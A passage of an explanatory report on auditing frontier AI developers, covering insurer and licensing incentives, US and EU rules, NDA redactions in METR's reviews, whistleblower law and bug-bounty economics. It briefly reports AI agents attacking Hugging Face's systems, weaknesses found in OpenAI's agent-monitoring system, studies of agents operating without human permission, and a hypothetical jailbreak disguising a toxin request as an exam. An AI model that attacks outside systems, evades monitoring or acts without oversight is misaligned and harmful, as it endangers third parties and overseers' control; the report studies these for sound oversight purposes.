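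An insurer would want an accurate audit because misjudging a model's risk could lose it money or customers. Suppose a safe model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, and an unsafe one has a 1% chance. The expected claims are $1 million and $10 million a year. An insurer that believes 70% of models are safe, but can't tell which, has to charge every developer at least $3.7 million a year to cover expected claims. A rival that audits its customers can offer safe developers a policy for $2 million. The first insurer is then left with the unsafe ones and, if it still charges $3.7 million, can expect to lose $6.3 million a year on each. An auditor that exaggerates the danger also hurts the insurer, because safe developers will go elsewhere.

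Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services". Two of the paper's many authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market, though according to the paper not every author endorses every claim.

An insurer would pay for far too little testing against disasters that cause much more damage than its policy covers, because it cares only about losses it has to pay for. Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion of damage, but the developer's policy covers only $1 billion. An audit that removed a one-in-1,000 annual risk of that disaster would save society an average of $100 million a year, but save the insurer only $1 million.

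An insurer has no financial reason to look for harms that never become claims. A patient who follows bad medical advice may never learn that it came from a model, and people's gradually increasing dependence on chatbots might be impossible to prove in court. In the worst outcomes that AI researchers fear, there may be no courts left to hear a claim.

Even for harms that do reach court, AI may be difficult to insure. Koivula and Tlaie think lower premiums for audited companies could encourage rigorous assessments, but they point out that AI risks, unlike car accidents, are systemic and global. A car insurer pays for one crash with premiums from thousands of drivers who didn't crash. If thousands of companies rely on the same model, a single flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. Koivula and Tlaie conclude that insurance would need strong liability laws to work well, since insurers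 would have few claims to pay if courts rarely held developers responsible.

A careless insurer could also go years before losing money. In the invented example, an insurer that covered an unsafe model without auditing it would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and its managers might collect bonuses throughout that time.

Insurers might want thorough searches but would have little reason to publish the results. An insurer that learns of a flaw can raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy until the developer fixes it. A public report would help injured customers sue the developer, and the insurer would pay the damages. If insurers took over auditing, the law would probably have to require them to publish the results.

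### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed a different system, called "regulatory markets". As AI Frontiers summarises it, governments license private regulators and hold them accountable for meeting safety standards, and AI developers must pay one of these regulators for oversight. Dean Ball compares the idea to bank supervision and calls his own version "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation. American bills usually call the private firms independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

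The argument for IVOs is that legislators and agencies understand the most advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules written in advance soon go out of date. Under this approach, the state only has to decide what outcomes it wants. Competing private verifiers, which know the technology better than the state does, work out how to test for those outcomes and update the tests as models change.

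AI Frontiers objects that, in the schemes lawmakers have taken up, developers would typically select and pay the firms that certify them. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but if developers choose among the licensed auditors, it works only if it excludes every lenient one. If a regulator refused licences to two of the three lenient auditors in the earlier example, a developer with an unsafe system would hire the third, and customers would still learn nothing from a pass. If the regulator instead picked the auditor at random from the eight it had licensed, a pass would raise a customer's confidence that the system is safe from 70% to about 95%.

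The choice between insurance and licensing depends largely on which harms matter most. An insurer that misjudges a risk pays for the mistake without anyone having to prove it was careless. Insurance therefore suits harms that are fairly common, can be priced and end up in court. A licensed verifier faces consequences for a bad audit only if the government notices and acts. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, which might make bad audits more likely to be caught and penalized.

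But a government can order verifiers to look for harms that no insurance policy would cover. Licensing therefore seems better for catastrophic risks, as long as someone other than the developer picks the verifier. A law could also require both licensing and insurance, with insurers policing everyday harms.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would introduce licensing nationwide. It succeeds the Great American AI Act, which never got beyond a discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the House referred it on 23 July.

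Developers would have to retain an IVO if, over three years, they had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The earlier draft directed the Center to establish "conflict-of-interest requirements" for verifiers. The new bill goes further by letting an Under Secretary of Commerce license an IVO only after finding that it had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry".

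The bill doesn't define that independence, but it gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding. A strict reading could disqualify Accenture, which helps businesses install AI models, and perhaps Transluce, because employees of AI companies provide much of its income. A loose reading might exclude only firms owned by an AI company. The phrase does cover one case that AEF-1 misses, since an auditor owned by a developer's competitor would not be independent of the industry.

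The developer would still choose its IVO. The bill's section on verifiers sets no minimum term and doesn't restrict dismissal, so a developer could apparently replace an IVO whose reports it disliked. It doesn't ban contingent fees either. The bill bans them only for a separate annual audit, which would check whether a larger group of developers had followed their own safety frameworks. The Under Secretary's rules could extend that ban to IVOs.

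Other provisions would make it harder to soften a report. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It would have to describe any material limits on its access. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which would be an independent check if a different IVO carried it out.

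The strongest incentive comes from the rules on losing a licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified failed to meet the required level of safety. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO would therefore have good reason to write down every flaw it found, but it might also list every flaw it could imagine, so that it could later point to the one that caused the failure.

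The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. In Acemoglu's model, the threat of a lawsuit kept auditors honest when they hoped to be reappointed. IVOs would also hope to be reappointed but would have much less to fear from the courts, so their honesty would depend heavily on the government's willingness to take away licences.

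### State laws

The governor of Illinois signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million, and the audits begin in 2028.

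The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party", and it may not make payment depend on the results. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest that the people who worked on the audit have.

The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but the money that a consultancy such as Accenture makes by installing the developer's models might not. The rule also covers only financial interests between the developer and its auditor. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire for an Illinois audit, but OpenAI could.

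Developers would also influence the audit's scope. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the Act, including whether it has followed the safety framework it wrote. The framework has to cover certain topics, but a developer that expects a strict auditor could keep its promises vague.

No other state has a comparable requirement. California's and New York's frontier AI laws only require large developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Virginia has no test of independence yet. It has ordered a study of how to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

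Sources disagree on whether California's SB 813 became law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026, lists two California bills as enacted: SB 813, which sets up working groups to write standards for IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. AI Frontiers reports that SB 813 failed, but it describes a bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, so the two accounts may refer to different versions.

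Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Certification by one of them will help a company in court but won't protect it completely. A developer can get this legal benefit from any approved IVO, even one its customers don't trust, so the scheme will rely heavily on the department's judgement. With at most five IVOs to supervise, the department should at least be able to examine each one closely.

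### The White House Accord and the EU's code of practice

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no test of independence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is two pages long and asks for four layers of control:

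- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

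Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that this leaves a serious gap, because the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that assesses controls it helped to design. Schellman sells accredited assessments, so Desai would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the criticism still seems correct. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. If those standards come to include a definition of independence, the companies will be deciding which auditors count as independent of them.

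The board committee could hire the auditor, which would take the choice away from the managers whose launch might suffer from a bad report. Directors also want the company to do well, so this would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. Mascellino says the committee oversees the auditors' reports but doesn't mention hiring.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Brundage and colleagues explain that its signatories must undergo "independent external evaluations", including after a model goes on the market. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to meet its obligations under the AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

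The requirement applies only as far as signatories can find qualified assessors. That is sensible while auditors are scarce, but if developers decide who is qualified, they could reject the strictest auditors and then report that they found nobody suitable. A public list of qualified auditors would make that excuse much harder to use, even if developers still chose and paid their auditors.

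## What non-disclosure agreements let auditors publish

Even if a regulator chose the auditor and a public fund paid for the audit, the auditor would still need to see the developer's secrets, and the developer would still want a non-disclosure agreement to protect them. That agreement can stop even an honest, thorough auditor from publishing a finding.

Developers have good reasons to want secrecy. Anthropic treats details of its computing and training as commercially sensitive. If an auditor finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, publishing the prompt would be reckless. Attackers can also steal secrets from auditors. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but an organisation that holds several developers'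 secrets is an obvious target.

These reasons apply to particular details, such as the wording of the prompt, but rarely to the fact that a safeguard failed. An NDA can keep the details confidential and still let the auditor report the failure, though a badly written one can prevent the auditor from disclosing either.

### What counts as confidential

A non-disclosure agreement can define confidential information narrowly, by listing items such as training methods and customers' data, or broadly, as everything non-public that the auditor learns. The broad definition can cover the auditor's own results. If an unreleased model gives dangerous answers in a third of an auditor's attempts, that figure is non-public information about the developer's product, even though the developer learned it from the auditor.

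Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). How much a definition this broad hides depends on how often the developer uses its right to redact.

Confidentiality can also extend beyond technology. METR's policy, which sorts information into six levels of secrecy, covers funding and relationships with developers as well as models. It correctly warns staff that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information by elimination. But readers of an audit need to know what the auditor couldn't see. If an NDA makes the terms of access secret, they can't tell whether the auditor's search was shallow.

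### Review, redaction, approval and delay

In a hypothetical draft report, a model gave instructions for making a toxin in 31 of 100 attempts after the auditor disguised the request as a chemistry exam.

An advance-review clause lets the developer read the draft and comment on it. The developer might notice that ten of the attempts, including six of the successes, used an old version of the model. The auditor would then correct the figure from 31 of 100 to 25 of 90, which makes the report more accurate. But the developer may also object to accurate wording. An auditor that wants another contract may agree to replace "failed" with "did not always hold", and readers would see only the final version.

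A redaction right lets the developer remove particular information. If the developer removes only the chemistry exam, readers still learn that the safeguard failed in 28% of attempts, and criminals learn very little. If the developer can also remove the numbers, the sentence becomes "the safeguard sometimes failed", and readers can't tell whether it failed in 28% of attempts or one in a thousand.

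An approval right lets the developer block publication of the report. The developer may never need to use it, because the auditor knows which sentences put publication at risk and can leave them out. Compared with a redaction right, an approval right mainly adds power over the report's conclusions. Developers can argue that a leaked secret can't be taken back and that an auditor may not realise which details are valuable, but a redaction right already lets them remove those details.

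An approval right can also discourage the auditor from searching. In the earlier example, each reported flaw added $60,000 to the auditor's reputation. If the developer blocked one report in five, the average would fall to $48,000 per flaw found, because a flaw that nobody hears about adds nothing. Under a fixed fee, the auditor would stop after 18 days instead of 41 and expect to find 0.8 flaws instead of 1.7. If the developer blocked a third of reports, the auditor would have no financial reason to do more than the contract's minimum.

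A delay clause makes the auditor wait to publish, usually so that the developer can fix a flaw before attackers read about it. On 22 October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The two testers, one from METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood in July. Whatever the reason for the three-month gap, publishing at once would have revealed the weaknesses before OpenAI had much time to fix them.

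Long delays can make a finding useless, however. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If Anthropic had been able to delay the March review by six months, customers would have read about the older model just as a newer one arrived. An agreement that lets the developer delay publication indefinitely gives it the same power as a right to approve what the auditor publishes.

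### Limits on criticism and on work for rivals

A ban on criticism, which lawyers call a non-disparagement clause, differs from the other clauses because it can cover facts that are already public. For example, it would stop an auditor from saying that a published safety policy is weak. A developer may want the ban because it fears that an auditor will use its inside position to make careless remarks sound authoritative. OpenAI used such clauses in its agreements with departing employees until May 2024, when it dropped them after press reports that staff could lose shares they had already earned. It is hard to know whether any AI auditor has agreed to such a clause, because auditors' contracts are usually confidential.

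METR's restrictions on its own staff are milder. Staff should not comment on a developer based on non-public information, and should avoid sweeping statements. For example, they may say that a company's safety framework lacks something METR recommends. But outside official publications, they should avoid saying that the company has nothing close to a certain capability, because listeners would reasonably guess that the remark was based on non-public information. The rule seems sensible, but as a result the people who know most about a developer often say less about it than people who are guessing.

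The developer may also want to limit whom the auditor works for, or to watch it work. Reuters reported in October 2026 that measures under discussion included having a company's employees observe embedded teams. An observer could stop an auditor from copying files unrelated to the audit. But an engineer is unlikely to tell the auditor about a test that managers skipped while a colleague is watching.

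A ban on working inside two developers at once does less harm if it applies to individuals instead of whole organisations. METR could then keep one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, with only a few senior people comparing the results. If the ban covered all of METR, nobody there could tell whether a practice at Anthropic was unusually careless or normal for the industry.

### Leaving without notice

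A right to withdraw silently can hide the fact that an audit took place. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. This was a pilot with no established template, and companies are probably more willing to try something new if they can quit without causing a scandal. The four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and withdrew.

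Readers can learn a lot from an unpublished report if they know it exists. Suppose that 30% of audits find a serious flaw, and that developers keep 60% of those reports unpublished but only 20% of the clean ones. Out of 100 audits, 18 reports of a serious flaw and 14 clean reports stay unpublished, so an unpublished report has a 56% chance (18 in 32) of describing a serious flaw.

The answer depends on how often clean reports stay unpublished too:

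| Share of clean reports that stay unpublished | Chance that an unpublished report contains a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| 60% | 30% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 0% | 100% |

In the first row, developers hold back both kinds of report equally often, so readers learn nothing when a report isn't published. In the last row, readers can conclude that an unpublished report found a flaw. A developer with a clean report therefore has good reason to publish it, since customers will otherwise suspect a flaw. As more developers publish their clean reports, customers have more reason to suspect the developers who don't publish.

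That pressure depends on customers knowing about the audit. Suppose only half of all models are audited, audited and unaudited models are equally likely to have a serious flaw, and nobody announces audits in advance. A customer who sees no report can't tell whether the developer is hiding one, so the chance that the model has a serious flaw, given what the customer knows, rises only from 30% to 36%. A developer with something to hide gains a lot from a silent exit, at the expense of developers that never commissioned an audit and now look slightly worse.

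Unpublished reports also distort estimates of how often audits find serious flaws. In the first version of the example, developers publish 68 reports, 12 of which contain a serious flaw. Someone who judged the industry by its published audits would conclude that 18% of audits find a serious flaw, when the true figure is 30%.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), in the document it published on 22 September, OpenAI also acknowledged a need to protect confidential information and intellectual property. How much that exception covers would depend on the contracts.

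On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), which summarises the report, both companies still wanted strict control until at least 5 October, two or three weeks after their promises. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

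OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all of its work, because evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. But it said that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work.

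New auditors are more likely to misread a test result or publish something dangerous, so Anthropic's reason is understandable, but advance review would catch the misreadings and redaction would remove the dangerous details. Approval rights also do the most harm with new auditors, because they have little reputation to lose and badly want a second contract, and readers have no earlier reports by which to judge them. If Anthropic counts Accenture as new, it can stop reports by the auditor with the most money behind it.

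METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so it belonged to the more trusted group. On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced METR's embedded access and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that Anthropic could still require redaction of certain sensitive findings.

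Both descriptions can be right, because METR decides whether a report appears and what it concludes, while Anthropic decides whether the public sees some of the evidence. METR's 2026 reports show roughly how much difference that makes.

### What readers lost from METR's reports

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved the non-public facts that METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report, which did not need their approval. METR calls this a meaningful improvement because earlier agreements required it to submit some reports for approval. The companies saw a draft one week before the planned publication date, and in response to their comments METR made minor edits for accuracy or added information.

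METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a mark. METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected its choices, including how hard it fought redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

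Dropping a claim that can't be defended is good practice, but an equally weak claim that was flattering might have stayed in. No contract clause required METR to be this careful, so a better NDA would not have prevented the omission. One reader commented under the report that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, but by October several of the companies had signed an accord promising to use outside auditors or evaluators, which should have strengthened METR's position.

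In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Radar Digital, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and could read more than 1,000 logs of the agents' actions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that the report omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they had marked.

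They also acknowledged that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. A statement about omitted information doesn't cover that kind of change. OpenAI's comments may have made the report clearer, milder or both, but only someone with the earlier draft could tell. When METR revised its critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both versions, with an appendix on the differences. Publishing drafts in the same way would show how a developer's comments changed the emphasis. Auditors might then write more cautious first drafts, but it still seems worth trying.

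On 20 October, METR published a review of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. But METR also reported that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The largest known redactions were in METR's 5 November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been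 surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

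Anthropic explained that the redacted details might help rival developers move faster. This is a better reason than most, because speeding up rivals could worsen the risk that METR was studying. It would also shrink Anthropic's lead. The public interest and Anthropic's commercial interest both support the redactions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

Because of the redactions, readers in November mostly had to rely on METR's judgement and had little basis for disagreeing with it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Other experts might have read it differently. By contrast, when Anthropic argued in February that its model posed very little risk of automating research, METR explained in its review that the argument relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, so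 readers could decide for themselves how much weight to give it.

A developer can also leave evidence out of its own report, in which case there is no redaction to mark. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

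METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was not false, and the private version gave some support for it, but a reader could easily have imagined a speed-up of 1.3. METR noticed the difference because it had read both versions, and it could tell readers because its terms allowed it to publish the criticism.

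### An agreement that hid the payer

NDAs can also hide who is paying. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the funding around the same time in an updated version of its paper. The disclosure became widely known only in January 2025, when critics pointed out that some mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

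Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI withheld a separate set to check the results. The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and no public evidence shows that it did.

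Epoch AI had built a test, which is not quite an audit of OpenAI, but people used the score as independent evidence of what o3 could do. They would reasonably have been more cautious about it had they known who paid for the problems and who could read them. OpenAI may have wanted to keep rivals from learning which abilities it was trying to measure. That is a real commercial interest, but it is a much weaker reason for secrecy than keeping a dangerous prompt from being published.

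An auditor that signed such an agreement today could not comply with AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose relevant potential conflicts of interest, and payment by the developer under evaluation is clearly one. An NDA should therefore never prevent an auditor from disclosing who paid for the evaluation, or at least not after the results are published.

### Making secrecy easier to check

The easiest remedy is to mark every redaction and give a general reason for it, such as "security" or "trade secret". Readers then know that something is missing and roughly how much. If the auditor marks only the redactions it considers important, as METR did in the Frontier Risk Report, readers have to trust its judgment. Occasionally the mark would itself reveal a secret. METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Even then,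 an auditor could usually publish the total number of redactions.

Readers learn more if the auditor can also state whether the missing material affects its conclusions. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR tried to indicate every place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. It is most useful if the auditor also says whether the hidden evidence makes the system look safer or more dangerous, as METR did in its October review. Before the audit starts, the contract should guarantee the auditor's right to make these statements. Otherwise the developer could redact them along with the evidence.

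Deadlines can stop a developer's review from becoming a veto. An agreement could let the auditor publish if the developer hasn't asked for specific redactions within, say, two weeks. An exception for flaws that the developer is still fixing would need its own deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. Some flaws in AI models may take longer to fix than ordinary software bugs, because the developer has to retrain the model. The auditor could still report on time that a serious flaw exists and publish the method later.

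None of these measures settles disputes over whether a particular detail is really a trade secret. Letting the auditor send the full report privately to regulatory officials who are allowed to see secrets could settle them. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, proposed that a federal centre analyse licensed auditors' reports. The FRONTIER Act's simultaneous delivery rule would also stop the developer from quietly toning a report down first.

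An official who sees the full text can compare it with the public version and object to redactions that only protect the company's reputation. The official can also act on a flaw that nobody should publish. But a private route does little for customers if the regulator keeps quiet, and officials who want their country's AI companies to succeed may prefer that. It works best alongside public marks, which show outsiders that there is something to ask the regulator about.

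### Do whistleblower laws cover auditors?

An auditor that has signed a restrictive NDA may still be able to report a serious danger to the authorities. Whistleblower laws can override private contracts to allow this, but some of these laws protect only employees.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law doesn't appear to protect a METR researcher who works in Anthropic's office on Anthropic's equipment, because METR is still the employer.

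Two US federal rules go further, though each is narrow. An SEC rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from telling the commission about a possible breach of securities law. Auditors' staff count as individuals, so they could report a developer that had misled investors about a model's safety. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. But that immunity applies to claims under trade-secret law, so a developer might still try to sue for breach of contract.

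Neither rule helps much if the developer has done something dangerous but legal. Obernolte and Trahan's draft included a section on protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but it never became law.

The European Union gives auditors much better protection. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects self-employed people and contractors' staff as well as employees. Someone who reports a breach through the proper channels, and has reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary, is not liable for breaking an NDA. No contract can remove this right. People who go public instead are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act.

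The directive also forbids a company to cancel a contract for services in retaliation, which would protect an auditor during an audit. But a developer could wait until the contract ended and hire a different auditor next time, and the first auditor would find it hard to prove that this was retaliation.

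## How a bounty programme works

Bounty hunters look for flaws in the hope of a reward. They usually have no contract to lose if they write a harsh report, whereas an auditor can lose its next one. They also choose which systems to examine. But the developer writes the rules for its rewards and usually decides whether a report meets them.

### From published rules to payment

Before testing a chatbot, a hunter reads the programme's scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw that can earn a reward. The developer sets the scope and can sensibly leave out known flaws and those that do little harm. A narrow scope also saves the developer money and keeps awkward subjects out of the programme. If the developer pays for toxin recipes but not for replies that encourage self-harm, few hunters will spend a week testing how the chatbot treats suicidal users.

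The developer also decides whether to accept reports from almost anyone, in a public programme, or only from invited hunters, in a private one. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, report that on HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, public programmes involved 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but received about ten times as many invalid reports. Inviting only proven hunters therefore saves the developer a lot of work sorting reports. But private programmes share a problem with audit contracts, because a hunter who criticises the developer in public may not be invited again.

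Programmes normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a hunter gains by submitting early, even if the report is half finished. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) notes that this race often leads to reports that lack essential details.

Staff at the developer or the bounty platform then triage the reports, sorting them into valid, invalid and duplicate. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes this process at curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. A team of seven maintainers handled three or four reports a week and usually replied within an hour. Assessing a report could take several of them hours or days, and most reports turned out not to describe a security problem. At Google, about one report in six led to a fix, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*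 (Brown and Jaycox, 2024). Rejecting a report quickly saves the triage staff time and the developer money, but a wrong rejection leaves a real flaw in place.

Worse flaws earn more, so somebody has to rate the severity of each valid report. Hunters gain from a high rating, but developers have to pay for it. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes hunters labelling every report critical. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the curl team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions below "high", so that label is usually wrong there. The curl team agrees the severity of a valid flaw with the person who reported it. Google publishes the maximum reward for each kind of flaw, but its own reviewers decide how much to pay.

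The developer also checks whether it already has a report of the same flaw, and it doesn't have to pay a reward if it calls the new one a duplicate. Two reports of the same flaw in ordinary software often point to the same line of code. With an AI model, people can disagree about whether two reports describe the same flaw, as with the earlier trick that worked in three languages. The hunter who reported later usually can't check the developer's decision, because the earlier report is secret.

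The developer's engineers then decide how soon to repair the flaw. In Sridhar and Ng's data, the median time to resolve a report was 52 days. Disclosure normally comes last, after the repair. A developer can gain customers' trust by publishing flaws it has fixed, but it may prefer to keep them secret.

### What a hunter can expect to earn

Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw earns $25,000 and a hunter has a 10% chance of finding one in 40 hours. There is a 60% chance that nobody else has reported it first, and an 80% chance that the developer accepts the report. The hunter's expected reward is

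$25,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80 = $1,200

or $30 an hour. Each row of the table changes one thing about the programme:

| Change | Expected reward for 40 hours | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 | $30 |
| More hunters join, so the chance of being first falls to 20% | $400 | $10 |
| A narrower scope excludes half of the flaws the hunter could find | $600 | $15 |
| Slow repairs leave known flaws in place, so the chance of being first falls to 45% | $900 | $22.50 |
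| The developer pays a year late, which makes the money worth 20% less to the hunter | $960 | $24 |
| The developer rates the flaw as minor and pays $5,000 | $240 | $6 |

A higher reward can attract more hunters, which lowers each one's chance of being first. If doubling the reward to $50,000 cut that chance to 30%, each hunter would again expect to earn $30 an hour. The developer would still gain, because more people would be searching.

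The hunter also faces a lot of risk that the average doesn't show. Any one 40-hour search has only a 4.8% chance of earning a payment. After 25 searches, or about half a year of full-time work, the hunter still has a 29% chance of having earned nothing. Many skilled people can't afford that, so a bounty tends to attract those with another income. Sridhar and Ng note that most hunters on HackerOne worked part-time and 27% were full-time students.

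### What rewards bought before AI tools

Hunters seem to move on when a programme gets harder, as this calculation would predict. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The rate of discovery usually peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A programme that was 32 times as old therefore turned up flaws at about a quarter of the rate.

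Later flaws in a programme paid more, but not enough to keep hunters working on that programme. In a single programme, a hunter's total reward grew with the number of flaws found, k, as k^1.40, while the chance of finding that many fell as k^−1.85. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it fell as k^−0.45 and at the tenth flaw was about a third of what it was at the first. For hunters who spread their work over many programmes, the expected payoff rose slowly, as k^0.19.

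Maillart and colleagues also found that existing programmes received fewer reports in months when new ones opened. In their simplest estimate, each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month for every new programme launched that month. Sridhar and Ng object that companies may have launched programmes because existing ones were doing well. But that should make launches coincide with more reports, so if anything the estimate would understate the loss.

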